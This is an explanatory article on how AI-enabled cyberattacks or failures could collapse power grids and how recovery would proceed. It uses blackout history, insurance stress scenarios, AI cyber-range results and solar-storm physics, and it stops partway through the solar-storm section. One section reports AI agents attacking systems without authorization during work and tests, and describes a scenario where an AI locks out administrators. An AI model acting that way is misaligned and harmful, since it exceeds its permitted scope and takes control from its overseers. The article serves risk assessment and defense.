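# Recovery after an AI-caused collapse of power grids and supply chains

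## How power grids work and what recovery means

A grid collapse is the loss of electricity across all or most of an interconnected network. If artificial intelligence (AI) caused one, whether because people used it as a weapon or because an AI system acted against its operators, a society would have to restart its power supply while the water, fuel, food and communications that depend on electricity were failing too. Nobody knows from experience how that would go. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study by the AI policy research group GovAI, estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

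The evidence therefore has to come from analogies. Engineers have studied solar storms and high-altitude nuclear explosions because either could damage electrical equipment over a very wide area. Hurricanes have wrecked real grids, and technical faults have shut down others that were in good repair. Each case resembles only part of the problem. Hurricanes show how slowly a broken grid recovers, for example, but not what happens when something intelligent interferes with the repairs. Judging which parts of each analogy apply takes some knowledge of how grids work and fail.

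### From power plant to home

*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report on the 2003 North American blackout, describes how electricity gets from generators to customers. Generators produce it at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A transformer then raises the voltage to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for the long-distance lines, which reduces the energy lost as heat. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and the heat loss in a wire rises with the square of the current, so ten times the voltage carries the same power with a hundredth of the loss. Near a city, more transformers lower the voltage in stages. Some factories take their supply at 12,000 volts or more, while North American homes receive 120 and 240 volts.

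Almost all electricity passes through several transformers on its way to a customer. The largest are custom-built and often weigh hundreds of tonnes, which makes them hard to replace when they break.

The lines form very large networks. The task force counted three in North America: one for roughly the eastern two-thirds of the United States and Canada, one for the west, and one for most of Texas. Later maps usually show Québec as a fourth. Only a few small direct-current links connect the networks, so trouble in one does not readily spread to another.

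A failure spreads easily within a power network. Alternating current divides among all the available paths, with more of it taking the paths that offer less resistance, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. When one line goes out of service, its load moves at once onto the neighboring lines, even if they lack the capacity to carry it.

### Why supply must match demand every second

A grid's wires store very little electricity, so generators must produce power at the instant customers use it. Batteries have loosened this constraint by storing surplus power for later use, but the power entering the network must still equal the power leaving it at every moment.

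What keeps small mismatches from causing immediate trouble is the weight of the machinery. The conventional generators on a network all turn in step, at a speed that sets the frequency of the current: 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. If a power plant fails, customers go on drawing as much power as before. The missing energy comes out of the rotation of the remaining generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls with them. Engineers call this stored rotation inertia. The rate of the fall in the first moments is

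df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

df/dt is the change in frequency in hertz per second, and f₀ is the normal frequency. ΔP is supply minus demand in gigawatts (GW), so a shortfall makes it negative. S is the combined rated capacity of the spinning generators connected to the grid, also in gigawatts. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds those generators could deliver their full rated power using only the energy stored in their rotation. H times S is therefore the total energy stored in the spinning machines. The 2 appears because that energy depends on the square of the speed, so losing 2% of the energy lowers the speed by only about 1%.

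If a 60 Hz system with 100 GW of spinning generators and an H of 4 seconds suddenly loses 10 GW of supply, its frequency falls at 60 × 10 / (2 × 4 × 100), or 0.75 Hz per second. If the lost supply came from spinning generators that also disconnected, only 90 GW of generators remain and the rate is 0.83 Hz per second. An H of 4 seconds is realistic. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 2 to 7 seconds for typical plants and about 3.9 for the western North American grid as a whole.

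The relation holds only for the first moments. *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (2025) adds a damping term to it, because many motors draw less power as the frequency drops. Denholm and colleagues estimate that this effect cuts demand by 1% to 2% for each 1% fall in frequency. Power plants with spare capacity also respond by opening steam or water valves, but the valves take time to move.

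In the worked case, the frequency falls past 59.5 Hz after two-thirds of a second. At that level, automatic switches in most of the United States begin to cut off blocks of customers, a last line of defense called load shedding. Denholm and colleagues work through a slower case, in which a system of thirty 1 GW plants loses one of them. Its frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second, which leaves about two seconds to act before any customer loses power.

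Load shedding can offset a large loss of supply. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American rules required each region to be able to drop at least 25% to 30% of its demand in steps, with the last step just above 57.5 Hz, the frequency at which generators disconnect to protect themselves. The 100 GW system should therefore survive, with about a tenth of its demand cut off. A collapse would require something worse, such as losses too fast for the switches to offset or a fault that load shedding does not address.

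### Cascading failure

A relay is a device that disconnects a line, transformer or generator when the voltage, current or frequency leaves a safe range. This protects one piece of equipment but shifts the burden onto whatever remains connected. A cascading failure is a chain of such events, in which each failure overloads or disconnects the next part of the system. Cascading failures have happened even when the protective equipment worked roughly as its designers intended.

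The blackout of August 14, 2003 cut power to an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Its main phase began with the loss of a single high-voltage line in Ohio and lasted about six minutes. Power surged around Lake Erie, and relays disconnected line after line, including many that had no fault. A line relay divides voltage by current and disconnects the line if the result is too low, since that normally indicates a short circuit. A large power surge at low voltage also gives a low result.

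The disconnections split the northeast grid into islands, sections that ran on their own. The task force found that 29 generating units had shut down before the first great surge and about 50 more as the network broke apart. Another 431 shut down after the islands had formed, when each island had to balance its own supply and demand. Around Detroit, the frequency rose to almost 61.7 Hz and then fell at 2 Hz per second, more than twice the rate in the worked case. The island that contained New York City automatically shed 7,115 MW of demand but still lost power. Most of New England, where supply and demand happened to be nearly in balance, kept power.

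Part of this was avoidable, because some generators disconnected in conditions that did not threaten them, or at settings that nobody had coordinated with load shedding. How much those settings contributed will stay uncertain, because investigators got no useful information about the cause for 40% of the generators that went offline during or after the cascade.

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed differently on April 28, 2025, when the voltage rose too high. Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating current that affects voltage without delivering net energy. When generators in southern Spain disconnected, the grid lost that absorption, and the voltage rose further, causing more generators to disconnect. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission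 operators, lists three losses of generation totaling about 2,000 MW within 20 seconds. Four seconds after the third, every alternating-current line to France and Morocco had disconnected. By then the frequency had dropped to 48 Hz, according to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute.

Load shedding activated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It corrects a shortage of generation, but the original problem was excess voltage. Shedding load tends to raise voltage further because it leaves lines lightly loaded.

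### Shutdown and damage

Neither of these fast cascades wrecked the region's grid. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost its entire national load of 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost all 5,900 MW of its load and took 12 hours. In 2003, parts of the United States waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout also kept it short, because they disconnected generators early enough to keep them fit to help rebuild the system. Extreme currents can melt conductors, and large frequency swings can break turbine blades.

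Hurricane Maria severely damaged 80% of Puerto Rico's power system in September 2017, and less than 20% of the electricity was back after a month, according to Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters*. More than six months after landfall, 53,000 customers still had no power, according to Rhodium Group's *The World's Second Largest Blackout* (2018).

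Recovery time depends largely on whether the grid's equipment survives. A grid that has shut itself off with its equipment intact can return in hours or days, once operators manage a black start, which means restarting power plants with no outside electricity. A grid with destroyed equipment can't fully return until replacements arrive, and large transformers can take a long time to be delivered. Puerto Rico is imperfect evidence for the second case, since a hurricane also blocks roads and floods homes, and an island is harder to supply than most places. But the gap between half a day and half a year is too wide for those complications to explain all of it.

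Even intact equipment may not bring a quick recovery if something keeps knocking it offline. GovAI treats this as a separate attack route, analyzing physical damage to critical equipment apart from triggering a cascading blackout and then sustaining it. Damage can also be partial. A region might get most of its power back within days and then ration it for months because a few important substations are out of action.

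### Restoration, recovery and the size of the outage

Restoration means getting electricity flowing to customers again. Recovery means the return of the wider economy and public services to roughly their earlier level. Yang and colleagues separate the loss of a service such as power from the loss of what people and institutions do with it, including medical care, schooling, business and household life. A hospital with its own generator, for example, may function throughout an outage. Restoration does not always bring recovery, because some losses outlast the outage. Researchers have modeled permanent migration, in which families leave because the power, water and school have all failed, and do not return once power is restored.

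Grid failures can also disrupt transport and food supplies. Yang and colleagues report that a 2008 ice storm, which brought down power systems across southern China, stranded about 5.8 million people in railway stations and led to food shortages and higher food prices in 11 provinces.

Recovery also depends on how far help has to come. All the blackouts described so far were regional, with working grids and economies outside them. The 2003 blackout affected about 10% of demand on the eastern network. According to FAU (2025), a German university, Spain and Portugal restarted their grids with hydroelectric plants and support from France and Morocco. The rest of Europe's power system was not disturbed. Repair crews came to Puerto Rico from around the United States.

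In a continental outage, there might be no working neighboring grid to supply power, and the crews who would normally travel to help would have their own networks to fix. A global outage would also idle the factories that make replacement parts. Recovery times from regional blackouts are therefore likely to be too optimistic for either case, though they can't be used to calculate by how much. An ordinary cascade could not cause a global outage because the world's grids are not all connected, so something would have to bring them down separately at about the same time.

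### Person-days without power

Outages that differ so much in size and length can be compared in person-days. One person without electricity for one day counts as one person-day. If the number of people affected changes, the total is the area under a graph of people without power over time. Utilities use a similar unit, the customer-hour, which *Resiliency metrics quantifying emergency response in a distribution system* (2025) describes as perhaps the most useful measure of an event's effect on customers.

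Ranking blackouts by customer-hours lost rather than by people affected changes the order. India's two blackouts of 2012 affected hundreds of millions of people but were short, and Rhodium Group estimates that they caused 2.5 billion lost customer-hours. Hurricane Maria affected far fewer people but had caused 3.4 billion by April 2018. Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in 2013, caused 6.1 billion, the most Rhodium Group could find outside of war.

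A customer in these figures is a household, so converting customers to people requires an assumption about household size. Rhodium Group equated 53,000 customers with 100,000 to 200,000 residents. At that ratio, Maria caused about 270 to 530 million person-days without power. GovAI's scenario, in which 100 million people lose power for a week, comes to 700 million person-days, which is larger than Maria but of the same general order. No cyberattack has ever caused an outage on that scale. GovAI's factor of ten thousand implies that the worst one on record caused about 70,000 person-days without power, equivalent to a small city losing power for one day.

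Person-days have a serious weakness as a guide to harm because they treat every day as equal. Seven hundred million people without power for one day and one million without it for nearly two years give the same total. The first is mostly an inconvenience, at least for people who do not depend on medical equipment, while the second would empty a city. Some of the research that Yang and colleagues review addresses this by counting hardship only when an outage lasts longer than a household can tolerate. Stored water, fuel and medicine run out at different points, so a total in person-days means little without the duration.

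## How AI could cause a grid to collapse

AI could bring down a grid in three ways. People could use it to attack, an AI system could attack without being told to, or many operators could rely on the same faulty software and lose control of their equipment even without an attack. The evidence for all three is thin. Recorded cyberattacks on grids date back to 2015, but all of them were small. AI systems have attempted cyberattacks that nobody asked for, though none is known to have targeted a power supply. Shared software has failed across whole industries at once, but has not yet brought down a grid.

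### Attacks on record

Russian military hackers broke into Ukraine's grid in December 2015 and left more than 200,000 people without power for several hours. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the attack to show that hacking can damage infrastructure. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. Both blackouts were local, so operators could fix the problem on site and reconnect to a main grid that had kept running. Cardenas, a researcher whom UC Santa Cruz (2024) quotes on the malware behind the 2016 attack, noted that no attack had yet collapsed a whole national system. He expected such a collapse to leave a country without power for several days.

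More recent attacks had even less effect on customers. In December 2025 attackers hit about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. They cut communications and damaged control equipment, but nobody lost electricity. In July 2026 a cyberattack shut down a British power plant for four days. The Irish Times reports that hackers linked to Iran were blamed, and that the British government said the plant was a small generator and its loss never put the wider energy system at risk. Losing one small plant for four days does not mean a four-day blackout, because other generators can cover its output.

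The same article mentions accusations that Iran caused a huge blackout in Turkey in 2015, which would change this record if true, but the European grid engineers who investigated it found overloaded lines and an ordinary cascading failure. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, although a senior energy official told McDonnell that the grid's expansion was giving attackers more targets.

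In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) judges it highly improbable that a cyberattack will black out tens of millions of people. In a public list of 873 state-linked cyber operations between 2005 and 2023, he found only eight that destroyed data or committed sabotage at energy facilities. The list is good evidence about the past, but nearly all of it predates AI systems that can carry out long attacks. It also reflects what states chose to do, and a state that could black out a rival may have good reasons not to.

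### What a $100 billion attack would take

In a July 2026 report for GovAI, Matthew van der Merwe starts from a level of damage and works backward to what attackers would need. For $100 billion in damage, he arrives at the week-long blackout of 100 million people already mentioned, which would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as the worst cyberattack on a grid so far.

GovAI's comparison, which puts the scenario four orders of magnitude above Ukraine's 2015 blackout, holds up. If the 200,000 Ukrainians each lost power for three to six hours, their total was 25,000 to 50,000 person-days, and the scenario's 700 million person-days is 14,000 to 28,000 times larger. If the 200,000 are customer accounts with two or three people behind each, six hours without power comes to 100,000 to 150,000 person-days, and the ratio falls to about 5,000 to 7,000. To the nearest power of ten, all of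 these ratios are ten thousand.

GovAI examines two pathways to a grid collapse. Attackers could damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascade and then sustain it. The main constraint on both appears to be operational, since the attackers would have to combine many different abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither pathway depends on one narrow technical skill that AI might suddenly supply.

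An attack that needs many sites is hard to keep hidden because each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice it. As an invented example, suppose a group tries to get into 200 sites, and each attempt carries a 2% chance that someone notices and alerts the other sites. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting into all 200 without an alert would be 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2%. Real attempts aren't independent, and companies often keep what they find to themselves, so the attackers' true odds could be better.

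Computer worms are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. In 2017 two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world within two months of a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that worst-case versions of those attacks could plausibly have caused around $100 billion of damage. It identifies writing top-quality code that exploits software flaws as the main technical obstacle to building such worms, because the other tasks are much easier. An AI system that could write this code would therefore make them far easier to build. Bringing down a grid, by contrast, has no single main obstacle of this kind, so a test of any one skill is weak evidence of whether a model could help to do it.

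It is harder to say whether AI loosens the coordination constraint. Copying a capable AI agent costs very little compared with training another skilled hacker, so AI might be unusually good at running hundreds of operations at once. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes and leave similar traces, so defenders who caught one could look for the rest.

In its grid study, GovAI considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed at that scenario alone. An AI system able to guide low-skilled people through such an attack would probably already pose worse dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and outside an active war, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so it is unclear how much the risk would rise with better tools. Grid attacks costing $10 billion look qualitatively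 easier, and GovAI suggests that they may be more useful thresholds for action.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models how AI might assist several kinds of attackers, and its scenario for a large grid involves the same restraint. A leading state-level group wants an attack it can launch quickly in a crisis. It aims to cause billions of dollars in losses and damage public confidence without making retaliation certain. About a million customers lose power, which is perhaps two or three million people, a small fraction of the number in GovAI's scenario.

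### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), a stress test for insurers by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack that it calls improbable. Malicious software lies hidden for months in power station control rooms in the northeastern United States. On a summer day, it damages 50 generators whose combined output equals about a tenth of the region's peak demand. The damage sets off a cascade of failures that cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC.

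About half of the affected area has electricity again within three days. Other areas have rolling blackouts for weeks, and parts of New York City have no power for up to two weeks. Much of this delay comes from companies waiting to reconnect undamaged generators because nobody knows what destroyed the others. Finding all the infected systems and finishing the repairs takes a year.

The trillion-dollar figure often quoted with this scenario comes from a more extreme variant in which 100 generators are damaged. The table shows all three variants. The days without power are an average over everyone in the region, which Lloyd's calculated as the area under its restoration curve. Multiplying that average by 93 million people gives the person-days.

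| Variant | Generators damaged | Weeks until 90% restored | Average days without power | Person-days (millions) | Direct revenue losses | Loss to US economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 50 | 2 | 3.8 | 350 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| S2 | 50 | 3 | 8.1 | 750 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| X1 | 100 | 4 | 13.8 | 1,290 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

Johansmeyer objects to Lloyd's cost estimates. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion, so he finds it hard to see how a blackout affecting not quite twice as many people could cost more than 24 times as much. Longer outages explain part of the difference. In 2003, most people had power back within 48 hours. If the average outage lasted about one day, that blackout caused 50 million person-days without power, and even the mildest Lloyd's variant has seven times as many.

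At that average, each person-day in 2003 cost between $140 and $200. Lloyd's direct losses come to about $173 per person-day in every variant, and GovAI's $100 billion comes to $143. The three figures are surprisingly close, given that they count different things in dollars of different years. The Lloyd's totals are so large because they include an estimate of indirect harm to the economy over the following five years, which multiplies the direct losses by four or more. Johansmeyer's objection applies much more strongly to that multiplier than to the direct losses.

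The figure of 93 million people is also somewhat high. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (Lloyd's, 2015) counts the whole population of two administrative regions of the grid, but a real cascade rarely follows such boundaries. Most of New England kept its power in the 2003 blackout, although it lies inside one of those regions.

The appendix has a worse problem in its history of past outages. One entry lists thunderstorms in July 2012 as knocking out 330 gigawatts in a region covering part of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, although the appendix puts peak demand in that region and its neighbor combined at 190 gigawatts. Someone probably entered figures in the wrong unit. The appendix then estimates how often outages of a given size occur, and its one-in-200-year outage exceeds what those two regions could generate in a month. These data can't support Lloyd's claim that its scenario falls within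 the one-in-200-year standard that insurers must be able to withstand.

Joe Weiss, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, thinks Lloyd's was too optimistic about repairs. In Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report*, he points out that the 2003 blackout ended within days because no critical equipment had broken. With 50 generators damaged, and probably transformers too, he considers restoration within even a few weeks very unlikely, since replacement can take many months. He is surely right about how long replacement can take, but his objection is strongest if transformers were damaged as well. If they survived and operators could restart everything else, the region could serve most people most of the time without the lost generators, because it would still have about nine-tenths of its generating capacity, and grids keep some in reserve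 for the hottest days.

In *Quantifying Improbability*, Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis (2018) of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tried to estimate how likely the attack is to succeed. They could not reconcile the scenario's figures for infected plants, vulnerable generators and damaged generators, so they had to choose an interpretation. They then simulated the campaign 500,000 times for each set of assumptions, giving the attackers a fixed chance of success at each plant and counting how often the total damage reached the level Lloyd's thought necessary.

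Attackers' chance of reaching their goal rises steeply with their success rate at individual plants. If capable attackers succeed at one plant in twenty, the attack almost never works. At one in ten, which is how Lee and colleagues read the scenario, they reach their goal in about 7% of runs. This rises to about 60% at one in five and over 98% at two in five.

The chance that a plan needing many successes will work typically rises this steeply with the success rate of each attempt. Suppose attackers try 200 sites and need 30. At a 10% success rate, they get 20 on average and have about a 2% chance of reaching 30. At 20%, they get 40 on average and have about a 97% chance. A modest improvement in AI tools or in defense could therefore matter a great deal.

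Nobody knows where real attackers fall on that curve, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and their model overstates the attackers' chances because it leaves out the risk of detection. They also adopted the doubtful assumption that losing this much generation starts a cascade. Automatic load shedding exists to handle a shortfall of about this size, and the wider eastern network would help. To cause a collapse, the damage would have to coincide with some other failure, so the simulated odds are closer to the chance of doing the damage than to the chance of a collapse.

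### What AI models can do against industrial systems

The best public tests of AI cyberattacks come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can attempt a complete attack. An attack takes 32 steps on the range that simulates a company's network and seven on the one that simulates an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over that period. The industrial system was much harder. The newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best result was three.

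In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both ranges. It finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. Researchers at the evaluation group METR estimated that AI's software engineering ability had been doubling about every 4.2 months. If that pace continued, the ability roughly tripled between May and December 2026, so the May results are best treated as a lower limit on what the strongest models can do now.

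In earlier attempts at the industrial range, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos got stuck on ordinary computing steps before they reached the control system, according to The Decoder. A lack of specialist knowledge about industrial equipment was apparently not the first obstacle. General progress in hacking could therefore make models better at attacking industrial targets, even if no one trains them for it.

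Three successes in ten still can't be turned into odds using Lee and colleagues' curve, because AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has entered the network. AISI also notes that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) found that AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases on undefended networks, but in only 0% to 55% when AI agents were added as defenders. In one scenario, a small model that an organization could run on its own computers detected the intruder in about 20 minutes, while a leading model took around two hours. The outcome depended heavily on how well the defenders could monitor the network, so a utility with poor monitoring should expect less protection from AI defenders.

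*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from June, also found that AI systems had real ability but large gaps. The systems it tested exploited genuine flaws and moved through networks like those of a business. But they missed parts of the network they could have attacked, lost their way in long operations, left warning signs and performed very differently from one run to the next. An attack on dozens of sites at once depends more on consistency than on an occasional excellent run.

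More people are also gaining access to these abilities. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, were closer to the leading models than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautions that this does not show whether open models will match the more recent jump by Mythos and GPT-5.5. AI also helps defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that small and medium-sized organizations, which run much critical infrastructure and can't afford many experts, have the most to gain from using AI for defense.

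### An AI system attacking on its own account

No AI system is known to have attacked a power grid without a person directing it, but AI agents have attacked other computer systems when nobody intended them to. In 2026, agents from OpenAI carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes the agents as rogue. OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research have published an independent investigation.

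In August 2026, AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted attacks during its tests that the testers had not authorized, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm. It said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also urged caution because its test setup had encouraged the behavior.

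These incidents show that an agent can go beyond its instructions and attack something outside its task. They don't show that an agent would try to cause a blackout or could organize a long campaign across many utilities. An AI system acting alone would face the same coordination problem as human attackers, but it might not be deterred by the threat of retaliation, which restrains governments. It would have a reason to avoid causing a blackout, because data centers run on electricity, but that reason would be weaker if it could keep running on backup generators or on computers in another country.

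A collapse could also be a side effect of something else an AI system was doing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives economic estimates for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In one of them, an AI system locks out administrators, keeps tightening its restrictions and brings essential services to gridlock. People then stop trusting AI and take other systems offline. It seems realistic that the human reaction would cause some of the disruption.

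One estimate of the cost is based partly on a scenario in which Hurricane Maria strikes the entire United States. Maria was chosen because it also caused months without electricity, closed ports and severe disruption to health care. It did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the island's annual economic output. But Maria wrecked the physical network, whereas an AI that locked out the grid's operators would leave the wires and transformers intact. Unless the AI also destroyed equipment or kept people out for months, the comparison probably overstates how long the power would be off.

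### Failure without an attack

Software can also take down many organizations at once by accident. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike led airlines to stop flights, hospitals to cancel surgeries and banks to stop processing payments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the cost at over $5 billion. Unlike a cascade, a fault in shared software could hit separate grids on the same day even if they aren't physically connected.

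Lee and colleagues concluded that if every control room used the same equipment set up in the same way, an attack that worked on one would work on nearly all of them, however good their other defenses were. They recommend keeping a variety of hardware, software and procedures. The advice applies equally to accidents, but AI could make it harder to follow if most operators buy products built on the same few models.

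The damage a shared fault could do depends on what operators let the software control. Today they use AI for jobs such as forecasting demand, as CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes. Operators use forecasts for the next few hours to balance supply and demand, and forecasts for the coming days to decide how much reserve generation to schedule. If many operators relied on the same model and it underestimated demand in an unusual heat wave, they could run short of power at the same time. Staff would normally see the shortage develop and could ration power by cutting off some customers before the whole system failed.

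Direct control would leave less time for that. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a blogger describes prominent grid security experts discussing how, not whether, to change North American security rules to allow AI in the systems that monitor and control the bulk grid. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that human operators currently stand between a digital intruder and the physical equipment, and that they help keep things running during and after an attack. Replacing them with AI could make a system easier to disrupt and harder to restore.

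AI can also affect a grid through the electricity its data centers use. According to Universal Asset Owners (2026), an investment newsletter that cites Reuters, a disturbance in July 2026 involved about 3% of the load on PJM, the grid for much of the eastern United States. Lights flickered from Washington to Chicago, and the system took about ten minutes to settle, although PJM said that reliability was never impaired. Federal regulators had just ordered binding reliability standards for large "computational loads", which include data centers. Data centers with similar protective settings could all disconnect during the same fault, and a sudden loss of demand unbalances a grid just as a sudden loss of supply does.

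A run of American technology failures in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell an accident from an attack. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) lists a daylong Microsoft outage that affected millions of users, a nationwide halt to flights that lasted hours, disrupted bank transactions, and trouble at Apple and the National Security Agency. Hackers also obtained customer data from JPMorgan Chase. Officials said they had no evidence that the incidents were connected or that there had been a coordinated attack, and they blamed the flight stoppage on an upgrade to aging equipment. Members of Congress from both parties asked for briefings.

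None of these incidents was a power failure, and no one has confirmed a common cause. Several unrelated breakdowns can happen in the same fortnight by chance, and worried people notice failures they would otherwise ignore. Emerson Brooking, a security researcher whom Skinner quotes, suggests that AI could still add to such failures without attacking anything, because AI tools are helping people find more software flaws and each repair risks knocking other systems offline.

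A grid operator who doesn't know what caused a collapse can't tell whether it is safe to reconnect generators. Reconnecting them is safe if the cause was a bad update that engineers have since withdrawn, but it could destroy them if an intruder still has access to the control systems. In the Lloyd's scenario, this uncertainty alone keeps working power plants shut down.

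## How much equipment a solar storm would destroy

Cyberattack scenarios mostly assume a level of equipment damage, but estimates for solar storms have a better basis. A storm can strain transformers across a continent within the same few minutes. Past storms have ruined some transformers, and engineers have spent decades modeling what a larger storm would do. Even so, published estimates of how many people would lose power range from about 5 million to 130 million.

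### From the Sun to the transformer

A severe storm begins when the Sun throws out a huge cloud of magnetized gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field and strengthens electric currents that circle the magnetic poles about 100 kilometers up. The currents can reach a million amps, and as they shift, they change the magnetic field at the ground, which creates an electric field. Engineers usually rate a disturbance by how fast the magnetic field changes, in nanoteslas per minute (nT/min).

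The rock under a power grid matters almost as much as the storm. The same disturbance produces a much stronger electric field over rock that conducts poorly, such as that of the Appalachians, than over the wet sediments of a coastal plain. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) notes that Virginia has both the highest and the lowest once-in-a-century electric fields of all the sites that geophysicists surveyed across the northeastern United States. *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (Love, Bedrosian and colleagues, 2026) shows that during the great storm of March 1989, American power systems had trouble where the ground conducted poorly and the field was intense.

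The electric field acts on a power line like a battery wired into it. In an example from Kelbert, a geophysicist quoted in the trade publication Enlit, a field of 20 volts per kilometer would put 4,000 volts on a 200-kilometer line in Maine. Transformers connect the line to the earth at each end, so the voltage drives a current up through one transformer, along the line and down through another. This geomagnetically induced current (GIC) rises and falls over seconds to hours, so slowly compared with the grid's 60 cycles per second that it behaves like direct current.

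At any one transformer, the current is roughly

GIC = a·Ex + b·Ey

Ex and Ey are the northward and eastward components of the electric field, in volts per kilometer. The constants a and b depend on the length, direction and resistance of the nearby lines and on how well the transformers are earthed. The formula treats the field as uniform over the area, while more detailed models add up the field along each line.

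Suppose a is 30 and b is 60, both in amps per volt per kilometer. A field of 1 volt per kilometer northward and 1 eastward sends 90 amps through the transformer's earth connection. This current divides among three parallel circuits, called phases, so each carries 30 amps. Tripling the field raises that to 90 amps per phase. If the eastward part of the original field pointed west instead, the two terms would partly cancel, leaving 10 amps per phase. The same storm can therefore strain one substation badly and have little effect on the next.

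These currents are small compared with the hundreds of amps a large transformer normally carries, but they do harm because they are steady. Alternating current magnetizes a transformer's iron core first in one direction and then in the other, and designers make the core only slightly larger than that swing requires. A steady current shifts the magnetism in one direction, so the core reaches its magnetic limit during one half of every cycle, which engineers call half-cycle saturation. In *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid*, John Kappenman (2010) calculated that a GIC of 25 amps per phase can raise the current a transformer draws to magnetize its core from under 1 amp to nearly 300.

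### Heating and voltage collapse

A saturated transformer can fail from heat. Magnetic flux that the core can't carry passes into the surrounding steel and copper and heats them, and in documented cases this has melted windings. A saturated transformer also draws far more reactive power. Hundreds of them saturating together lower the voltage across the network, and if the grid runs out of reactive power to supply, the voltage collapses. In the Spanish blackout of 2025, the voltage rose too high instead, but both kinds of failure end with relays disconnecting everything.

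The two processes run at different speeds. Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, model the temperature of a transformer's hottest metal parts as

T = T_oil + ΔT · (1 − e^(−t/τ))

T_oil is the temperature of the surrounding oil, which they set at 90°C. ΔT is how much hotter the part would get if the current flowed indefinitely, t is the time since the current began, and τ is a constant for how slowly the part warms. If τ were ten minutes, an illustrative value, a current lasting a minute and a half, which is long enough for voltage to collapse, would produce about 14% of the full rise.

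An early collapse may therefore save equipment. Once the alternating current stops, a transformer's core no longer saturates 60 times a second. Relays will also have disconnected many of the lines, which breaks the path that the induced current needs. Everyone loses power, but most of the transformers are still usable and operators can restart the grid within days. If the voltage holds instead, people keep their power while transformers heat for hours. A unit that burns out can take a year or more to replace, so a storm that seems milder at first could cause a longer blackout.

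A grid collapse only partly protects equipment from a solar storm, because transformers can be damaged before the power goes out. When engineers at the utility Hydro-Québec raised the direct current in a test transformer from 12.5 to 75 amps, part of it heated sharply within three minutes. A transformer in New Zealand failed just as a storm arrived in November 2001. Storms can also last for days, so operators who restart the grid too early would expose the same equipment again.

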